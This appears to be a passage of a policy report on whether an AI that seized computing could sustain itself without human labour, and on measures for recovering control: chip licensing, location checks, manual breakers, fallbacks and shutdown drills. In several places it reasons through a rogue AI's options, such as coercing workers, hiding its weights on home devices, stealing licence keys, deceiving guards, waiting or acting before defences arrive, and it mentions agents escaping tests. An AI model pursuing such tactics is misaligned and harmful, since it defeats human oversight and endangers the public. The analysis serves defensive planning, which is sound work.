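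Hyperscale Data, an American company, plans to use 143 Chinese-made humanoids at its data center in Michigan, according to ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД*. They cost $13.4 million in total, or about $94,000 each. The first 30, due in the third quarter of 2026, are meant to learn by working alongside people, so the purchase is little evidence of what they can already do.

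Engineers who plan data centers in orbit have had to consider how to run them without technicians. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes an uncrewed one-megawatt site with standardised parts that machines can replace, enough spares for six months, and visiting robots that can replace the ones stationed there. At a gigawatt, the design still includes technical staff, warehouses and repair facilities. No data center on Earth appears to have robots that can do all of this maintenance, including repairing pumps and each other.

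Partial automation could still hinder a recovery. If an AI controlled a robot that could press power buttons, it might turn a server back on after a technician had switched it off and left. Cutting the cables or removing the server would prevent that.

### Where new chips come from

An AI that wants to grow, or to replace worn-out hardware for decades, needs new chips. Making the most advanced ones involves work that only a few companies can do.

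| Stage | Main companies | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Nvidia and Google, with software from Synopsys and Cadence | Plan and check the circuits, mostly at a computer |
| Lithography machines | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | Build, align and repair machines with more than 100,000 parts |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Adjust and repair the machines, and find out why chips are defective |
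| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | The same work, for memory chips stacked on top of each other |
| Packaging | TSMC | Maintain the equipment that joins processors to memory |

Chip design is the easiest stage for an AI to take over because the result is a computer file. A fab, or chip factory, then uses light to print the design onto silicon wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that print with it. Each machine costs around $200 million and produces the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. ASML sells fewer than 50 a year and stations engineers at customers' fabs to keep the machines working.

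TSMC makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. A wafer spends at least about three months in the factory and goes through more than 1,000 steps. The finished chip also needs very fast memory from one of three companies. Another factory then mounts the processor and memory on a thin base. The base often needs an insulating film, nearly all of which comes from the Japanese food company Ajinomoto.

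This makes new chips a strong chokepoint, since closing any one of these stages would eventually stop production. But that would also deprive everyone else of new chips, so people would do better to control who gets the finished ones.

Much of the skill involved in making advanced chips isn't written down. TSMC had already built many similar fabs when it announced its first advanced fab in Arizona in May 2020, but it still sent experienced technicians from Taiwan because it couldn't find enough local workers with the right skills. The fab began mass production in late 2024.

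### Automated fabs

In a modern chip fab, vehicles on ceiling rails move sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software routes each box. The fab can process wafers for hours with hardly anyone on the production floor.

Moving wafers is much easier to automate than repairing the machines that process them. Technicians still open the machines, clean the chambers and replace worn parts. Other companies deliver the chemicals and make the spare parts.

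In March 2021, a fire damaged a highly automated chip factory owned by the Japanese company Renesas. As many as 1,600 people a day worked on the repairs, including staff from equipment makers and construction companies. Production restarted after about a month and took roughly two more months to return to normal. An AI that controlled only the factory's software could not have replaced those people.

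In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how long AI hardware will depend on human labour. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on the knowledge needed to run the factories because automating the work is profitable. She also expects future systems to be good at learning unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

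Lee isn't sure that automation would be so profitable. He suspects that fabs have already automated most routine tasks, and that the remaining staff are there to deal with problems. If so, replacing them would save their wages but might not produce many more chips.

### Would an AI destroy itself by getting rid of people?

If everyone died tomorrow, today's AI systems would soon stop too, because power stations need workers. A post from the research group AI Impacts argues that killing everyone would therefore be suicide for an AI. The AI would also have to replace its chips, which the post says last about five to seven years. It might believe it could make replacements by itself, but it couldn't be sure without trying. People would notice an AI practising chip manufacturing much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals.

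The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals. An AI that didn't care about its future might destroy itself along with everyone else, though AI Impacts points out that it would also have less reason to seek power. A commenter objects that the post overstates the difficulties because it includes no serious attempt to solve them from the AI's side.

The argument is fairly convincing about sudden extinction in the near future, but much less convincing about a partial seizure. A car thief depends on the car industry but doesn't need any car maker's cooperation. Similarly, an AI in a leased data center can rely on chip factories that people keep running for their own benefit, and it only needs to get hold of some of the chips.

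An AI that lost most of its access to human labour could pay or coerce a smaller group of people. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. If automation reduced the number to thousands or hundreds, she thinks a few coerced people or willing defectors could become a serious concern. They might not need much training, because the AI could direct them through cameras and earpieces.

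Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. But he thinks it would take far more than thousands of people, because much of the work is in remote or awkward places. If an AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do whatever the machines can't. This is a strong objection to the idea that a small group could sustain a whole industrial economy, but it doesn't apply to a few dozen servers, which need only a part-time technician.

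The AI could also keep running on existing chips. Nvidia shipped more than 3 million data-center chips in 2023, and Cao and colleagues say that data centers typically replace theirs after about three years. The chips Cao and colleagues used cost $10,000 each in 2018 and about $60 in March 2026, when a 128-chip cluster would have cost about $22,000. The cluster has about 2,000 gigabytes of chip memory, twice what Kimi K2's weights take up. Amazon also uses robots to process old hardware, which adds one or two years to its useful life, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026).

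Old chips, however, use a lot of electricity. When running a model with 70 billion weights, the second-hand cluster used about 40 times as much electricity per word as Nvidia's B200 chips. An AI that relied on such chips would have higher power bills and be easier to find.

Finally, the AI could wait. If companies automate fabs and mines for profit, the AI doesn't have to practise these jobs secretly, and the warning sign that AI Impacts hopes for may never appear. Waiting is also risky, though, because people might replace the AI before it acts.

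### Forecasts of an economy without human labour

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes watching for the point at which AI systems could survive and keep increasing in number without people. They would have to run the power stations, mines, fabs and robot factories, and deal with whatever went wrong. She considers this plausible within five to ten years, and in the later discussion she says it is more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

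They disagree most about what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks the main limit is their intelligence. If she is right, better AI software could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. She also considers a much more speculative possibility, in which very capable AI invents tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological, and needs far fewer conventional robots.

Lee also thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem. Human hands have many touch sensors and can control their force precisely, while current robots find it hard to pick up an object without crushing it. Robots also break down too often. A humanoid that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't much use, however clever it is. He points out that sidewalk delivery robots seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier, but they still aren't everywhere.

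Even after somebody builds a robot as capable as a person, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion good ones. The estimate is sensitive to how fast production grows and how many robots are enough. Starting from 13,000 humanoids in 2025, the total ever made would pass these milestones:

| Growth in yearly production | 1 million robots | 100 million robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
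| 50% a year | 2034 | 2045 |
| 100% a year | 2031 | 2037 |

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so the first column is closer to her view. But these dates assume that growth never slows and that the robots can do the work, which is the point in dispute. Counting humanoids could also miss a lot of progress, since a specialised machine is often cheaper and more reliable than a humanoid.

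Lee's scepticism about robots seems well founded for the next few years, because robots have done little in data centers so far. His median forecast of 50 years is harder to defend, because AI systems may soon do much of the engineering needed to improve robots. Cotra's forecast depends on automation reaching every essential job, including obscure ones that nobody has much reason to automate. Both say they would change their minds if robots improved much faster or slower than expected over the next few years.

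### Days, months and years

How soon the lack of labour would hurt an AI depends on what it is trying to do:

| Time after the seizure | What the AI could run short of | Who would be affected most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days | Fuel deliveries, power-station operators, and people to reset equipment by hand | A large site without a dependable grid connection |
| Months | Technicians, spare parts, clean filters and treated cooling water | A large campus, or a small cluster without a single helper |
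| Years | New chips, and replacements for worn-out machines | An AI that is trying to grow or keep up with newer models |

In the first few days, people's access to the building matters much more than the AI's need for repairs. On-site power is the main exception, because a gas plant or reactor may need operators every day.

People could shrink a large operation over several months by withholding parts and technicians, if no government or company supplied them instead. This would work badly against the scattered agent, because the owners of the hacked servers would keep repairing them for their own use, unaware that they were also maintaining the AI.

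The water company's engineers, by contrast, can't stop maintaining the pumps and pipes without cutting off their own customers, so they have to continue whether or not they have removed the AI.

Over several years, an AI without new chips would fall behind even if its old ones kept working. Goedecke mentions a report that a newer Nvidia chip draws twice as much power as an older one but does five times as much work. People who still controlled the fabs could keep buying better chips for their own AI systems, so a long standoff would favour them.

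That advantage would last only as long as the fabs needed people. An AI that captured a large stock of new chips in late 2026 could probably keep some of them running into the early 2030s. If Cotra's forecast is right, robots might be able to make replacements by then or a few years later. If Lee's is right, the chips would probably wear out decades before robots could make more.

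## What preparation would make recovery more likely?

Most tools for stopping a rogue AI work only if people install them before it escapes control. The data center that burned in Strasbourg, for example, had no single cut-off switch, and nobody could have installed one during the fire. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that governments still have no common framework for analysing and responding to a loss of control.

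The main options remove different obstacles to recovery:

| Measure | Obstacle it removes | What it costs | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip registry | Nobody knows where the capable chips are | Record-keeping and inspections | Hacked chips look normal, and older chips may be missing |
| Location checks | Owners move chips secretly | New chip features, and servers to test them | Someone copies a chip's secret key |
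| Chips that need a licence | People can't get into the building | New chip designs, and a very reliable licensing service | The AI steals the key that signs licences |
| Manual breakers | Backup power or software keeps the servers running | Equipment, and staff nearby | The AI deceives or bribes the staff |
| Limits on where models may run | Copies are in too many places | Less privacy and less freedom to use AI | Copies are already outside |
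| Fallback systems | A shutdown would stop an essential service | Spare hardware and regular practice | The fallback is too weak, or has the same flaw |
| Rehearsed shutdowns | Staff don't know what to switch off or whom to call | Staff time and short outages | A real AI resists in ways the drill didn't include |

### Which measures are ready?

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. In a July 2025 paper, they graded 35 measures by how ready the technology is. Fifteen got a high grade, meaning no technological hurdles, and 12 got a medium grade, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. The other eight got a low grade because they have no working prototype.

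| Grade | Measures that would help after a seizure |
| --- | --- |
| High | Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers, controls at the data center such as kill switches for chips, limits on releasing powerful open-weight models |
| Medium | Gathering chips into registered data centers, protecting weights from theft |
| Low | Location reporting and usage controls built into chips, monitoring by software, monitoring home computers, models that run only on particular hardware |

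The grades cover only the technology. Inspectors could start work with today's equipment, but owners and foreign governments would have to let them in.

The paper also lists measures for an emergency, without rating them. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could check that their customers are human. Security teams could look for weaknesses in widely used software before an AI finds them, and governments could run campaigns to persuade people not to help rogue AIs. Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down an AI confined to data centers is technically fairly simple, but tracking one down could be effectively impossible if it has spread widely. They also think governments may not take any of this seriously until an emergency has happened.

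### Chips that report their location or need a licence

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most

200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres away.

An AI could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but not closer. The check could therefore show that a chip was still in the right country, but not which building it was in. The low grade for this measure may be slightly out of date, because Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind.

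A licence would go further and let people stop a chip from a distance. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, for chips that need an "operating license" to work. In one possible design, a licensing body uses a secret key to sign a short message that names the chip and an expiry date. The chip checks the signature and stops working if no new message arrives before that date. The licensing body could therefore stop a captured chip by not renewing its licence, even if a hostile government were guarding the building.

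How long a licence lasts matters a lot. If licences last 30 days and expire on different dates, a captured chip keeps running for 15 days on average. An AI that doubled its number of copies every three days could grow 32-fold in that time. One-hour licences would stop the chip within an hour, but if the licensing service failed for an hour, every licensed chip in the world would stop.

The licensing body would still need to know which chips to cut off. If an AI had hacked into a company's data center, the company would keep renewing the licences without knowing it was helping the AI. An AI that stole the signing key could license its own chips for years. Chips made before the rule wouldn't need licences, and many could last into the 2030s.

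CNAS says versions of the technology already exist but need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also says countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all the most advanced ones include the control. Many governments would probably hesitate to buy chips that Washington could switch off.

### Limits on where capable models may run

If capable models could run only in registered data centers, investigators would have fewer places to search. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would ban anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

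This limit is better at preventing secret training than at preventing inference. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, and 16 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would need about five years to do that many. But each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have

16 × 80 = 1,280 gigabytes,

which is enough to hold a model the size of Kimi K2. An AI could therefore run a copy of itself on an unmonitored site without breaking the limit. The limit would do more against the leased cluster, since an AI that wanted to keep 300 such chips outside monitored facilities would have to spread them over at least 19 sites.

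Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up some useful AI, impose costs on industry, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist yet. No treaty could recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, so theirs would work best for models that developers haven't released.

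### Breakers that software can't override

Gruetzemacher recommends that all large power plants and grids keep a rapid shutdown that people control physically and that hackers can't bypass through software alone. Restarting would be harder than shutting down, because it would take two people, each of whom had to prove their identity in person. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of deceiving each person, it would have only a 1% chance of deceiving both and getting a restart.

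The same arrangement would work for data centers, as long as the switch also cuts off the batteries and generators. Keeping one person on site around the clock to use it takes about five employees. At $100,000 each, they would cost $500,000 a year, which is trivial for a gigawatt campus but about twice the cost of renting the chips for one copy of Kimi K2. Small sites could instead leave a key with the local fire service, which already has to cut the power to burning buildings.

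A power switch that is easy to use also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. Data-center workers have caused outages by mistaking an emergency power-off button for the one that opens the door. Covering the button or requiring a key prevents most such mistakes but adds a few seconds to an emergency shutdown.

### Fallback systems for essential services

A hospital whose main AI is off might use an older model to sort urgent scans from routine ones, and postpone the routine ones until the main AI is back on.

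The hardware could be fairly cheap. A small model fits on one data-center chip, which costs about $40,000 with its share of a server. Giving one to each of the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States would cost about $240 million, though testing the systems and training staff would probably cost more. A security executive quoted by ITPro says smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models, so they may need the most help.

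The fallback should run on separate machines, because an AI that controls the main system could otherwise disable the fallback too. It should also come from a different developer if possible, because an older version of the same model may share the weakness that let the main one go wrong. A rival's current model avoids that problem but may be overloaded in a large outage.

Fallbacks also get worse with time if nobody maintains them. As the main AI improves, a hospital may give it work that the old model can't do and that no employee remembers how to do. The water company could guard against this by running its pumps by hand one day a month. The pumps might run less efficiently on those days, but workers would find any valves that had rusted shut.

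### Deciding how to respond

Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 would have officials choose their measures before an incident, according to its severity and whether an AI is working against them:

| Class | Accident: automatic circuit breakers | Adversarial AI: escalating measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: at most one facility | Automated kill switches, and steps that need a person's approval | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, AI tools that hunt the rogue AI |
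| 1: restrictions on critical infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Cutting networks, denying the AI computing power, joint action with other countries |
| 2: widespread shutdowns | Shutdowns coordinated across many countries | Shutting down power and production |

A circuit breaker acts without waiting for someone to decide, and people can reset it quickly. Nuclear reactors have one that stops the reaction when a reading leaves the safe range. Gruetzemacher thinks companies and regulators could install circuit breakers for AI now with little political difficulty. The breakers should also fail safe, disconnecting the system if they stop working. A hacker could then stop the service by attacking the breaker, which is another reason to have a fallback.

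Each escalation needs its own decision, made by more senior people as the measures get harsher. Each measure stays in place until officials have verified that the threat is gone. OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet a day after the company resumed its tests in July 2026, which shows the risk of lifting measures too early.

Gruetzemacher gives a more elaborate example, in which an AI hides its weights on people's phones and home computers, along with a small program that reads the news. When the program reads that the authorities are lifting the restrictions, it restarts the AI, which would run very slowly across so many small devices.

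Nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, and nobody can keep the power off in a whole country for long. Gruetzemacher suggests that if officials had stopped the AI by cutting the power, they could disconnect the networks before turning the power back on. Computers could then restart in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers checked them. The surest method would be to replace the computers and network equipment altogether, but he doubts that anyone would do this unless the damage were close to existential.

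The framework also depends on telling an accident from an attack, which Gruetzemacher leaves to future work. If an automatic breaker treats an AI's attack as an accident, it may stop the AI for ten minutes and then reconnect it. Circuit breakers would be safer if they disconnected automatically but reconnected only with a person's approval, at least where an outage of an hour or two wouldn't kill anyone.

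### Could safeguards hold against a superintelligent AI?

Vermeer, whose study of worldwide shutdowns was pessimistic, is more hopeful about protecting infrastructure in advance. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even an AI far more intelligent than people would be bound by the limits of physics, computation and information theory. Defenders could base safeguards on those limits instead of trying to outsmart the AI. The aim is to block every attack that is certain to work, so that the AI has to rely on attacks that might fail or reveal it, such as persuading people.

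Encryption shows how such a limit works. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, or about 10^77. A computer that could try 10^30 keys a second, far more than any real one, would on average need

2^255 ÷ 10^30 ≈ 6 × 10^46 seconds,

or about 2 × 10^39 years, to guess the right one. However, this rules out only guessing. Nobody has proved that ordinary encryption has no shortcut that a cleverer attacker could find. There is a proof for the one-time pad, in which both sides share a random key as long as the message and never reuse it, but that is too cumbersome for most purposes.

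Physical limits are often firmer than software limits. For example, a program can't close a breaker that has no motor, and an old satellite phone sends data too slowly for an AI to copy itself quickly.

Critics reply that people have already beaten many of these safeguards. Stuxnet got into an Iranian plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive. A slow connection can still carry orders, and an attacker who can persuade someone to hand over the key doesn't need to break the encryption.

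Vermeer and Heitzenrater's answer to persuasion is to require several people to act together. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each guard and needs three of them, it succeeds one time in 1,000. But if it can try this at 1,000 sites, the chance that it gets into at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

With five guards at each site, that chance falls to about 1%. These figures are right only if the guards judge independently, but a forged order from their shared boss might fool all of them.

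Critics also argue that an AI could do terrible harm through weapons, chemical plants, water supplies or hacked cars, and that securing all of these could take years, perhaps longer than building a superintelligent AI. The AI might also invent weapons that nobody had thought to guard against. But critics do see one big advantage in hardening, since it would also protect people from criminals or hostile governments using an AI that obeyed them.

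The objection seems right about protecting society as a whole, but recovering from a partial seizure requires much less. People would be in a far better position if they could keep control of the power to large data centers, the keys that license chips, and a way to reach each other without the internet. There are few enough of these to protect properly.

### Would preparation deter an AI or provoke it?

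Gruetzemacher argues that good preparation would not only make a shutdown more believable but also deter an AI by making a takeover harder to plan. Suppose an AI values a successful seizure at 100, continuing to obey at 10, and a failed seizure at 0. It will attempt a seizure only if its chance of success is above 10%, so preparation that cuts that chance from 20% to 5% would deter it.

An AI that people are about to replace might value continuing to operate at only 1. It would still try with a 5% chance of success, so preparation wouldn't deter it. But it would succeed only a quarter as often as it would without the preparation, so people would still be much safer.

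Announcing defences before they are ready could prompt an AI to act early. If officials say that licensed chips will arrive in two years, an AI that expects its chance of success to fall from 20% to 5% has a reason to act now. An early attempt would be easier to reverse in some ways, since the AI would have fewer chips and society would depend on it less, but the new defences wouldn't be ready. Governments could reduce this risk by first putting quick measures in place, such as manual breakers.

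Preparation could also make an AI more secretive. It might avoid doing anything that looked unusual, win over the people who issue the licences, or make itself so useful that nobody wanted to switch it off. Fallback systems are a good defence against the last tactic.

It therefore makes sense to publicise some defences and keep others quiet. A padlocked breaker works just as well if the AI knows about it, and can deter the AI only if it knows, whereas a list of warning signs works better if the AI hasn't read it. This is fairly speculative, since none of the agents in the 2026 incidents seems to have been planning a seizure that a threat of shutdown could have deterred.

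### Has anyone practised a shutdown?

In a realistic drill, staff would get an unexpected order to stop a real cluster and then check that its work had stopped and hadn't moved elsewhere. The exercises that governments and AI companies had described publicly by December 2026 were mostly discussions.

In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to SecurityWeek. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that they met at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. They practiced sharing information and cooperating, not shutting down an AI.

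OpenAI says its teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. Much of the planning NDTV describes at AI companies concerns how the public and politicians would react to a disaster.

Companies have tested some parts of a response. Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that the system caught only eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed half of them in every run. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

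After an alarm, OpenAI staff now have to pause the agent's activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. This rule could have made a difference on 27 June 2026, when on-call staff saw no need to stop a test that was already going wrong. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in, but it made that judgement in hindsight.

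Real incidents are better evidence than discussions. AISI stopped all its misbehaving agents within an hour of the alert, though they were running on its own machines. The Tom's Hardware article *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused its testing after a kill switch failed to stop an agent, but gives no details.

Utilities and hospitals regularly rehearse power failures, and some may have practised AI shutdowns without announcing it. But most power drills train people to keep equipment running, whereas against a rogue AI they would need to shut equipment down.

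Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any systems and are no longer doing anything. The drill has to cover agents working together, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

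A few successful drills wouldn't show that recovery is reliable. If 20 drills in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 successes in a row. Early drills are more useful for finding mistakes, such as a phone number that nobody answers or a generator that restarts by itself.

An AI might also stop when told to in a drill only because it recognises the drill. Organisations should therefore test, preferably in an isolated building, whether they can cut off an agent that has been told to keep working. They should take care when testing essential services, because a test can itself cause an accident. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether its turbine could keep the cooling pumps running in a power cut.
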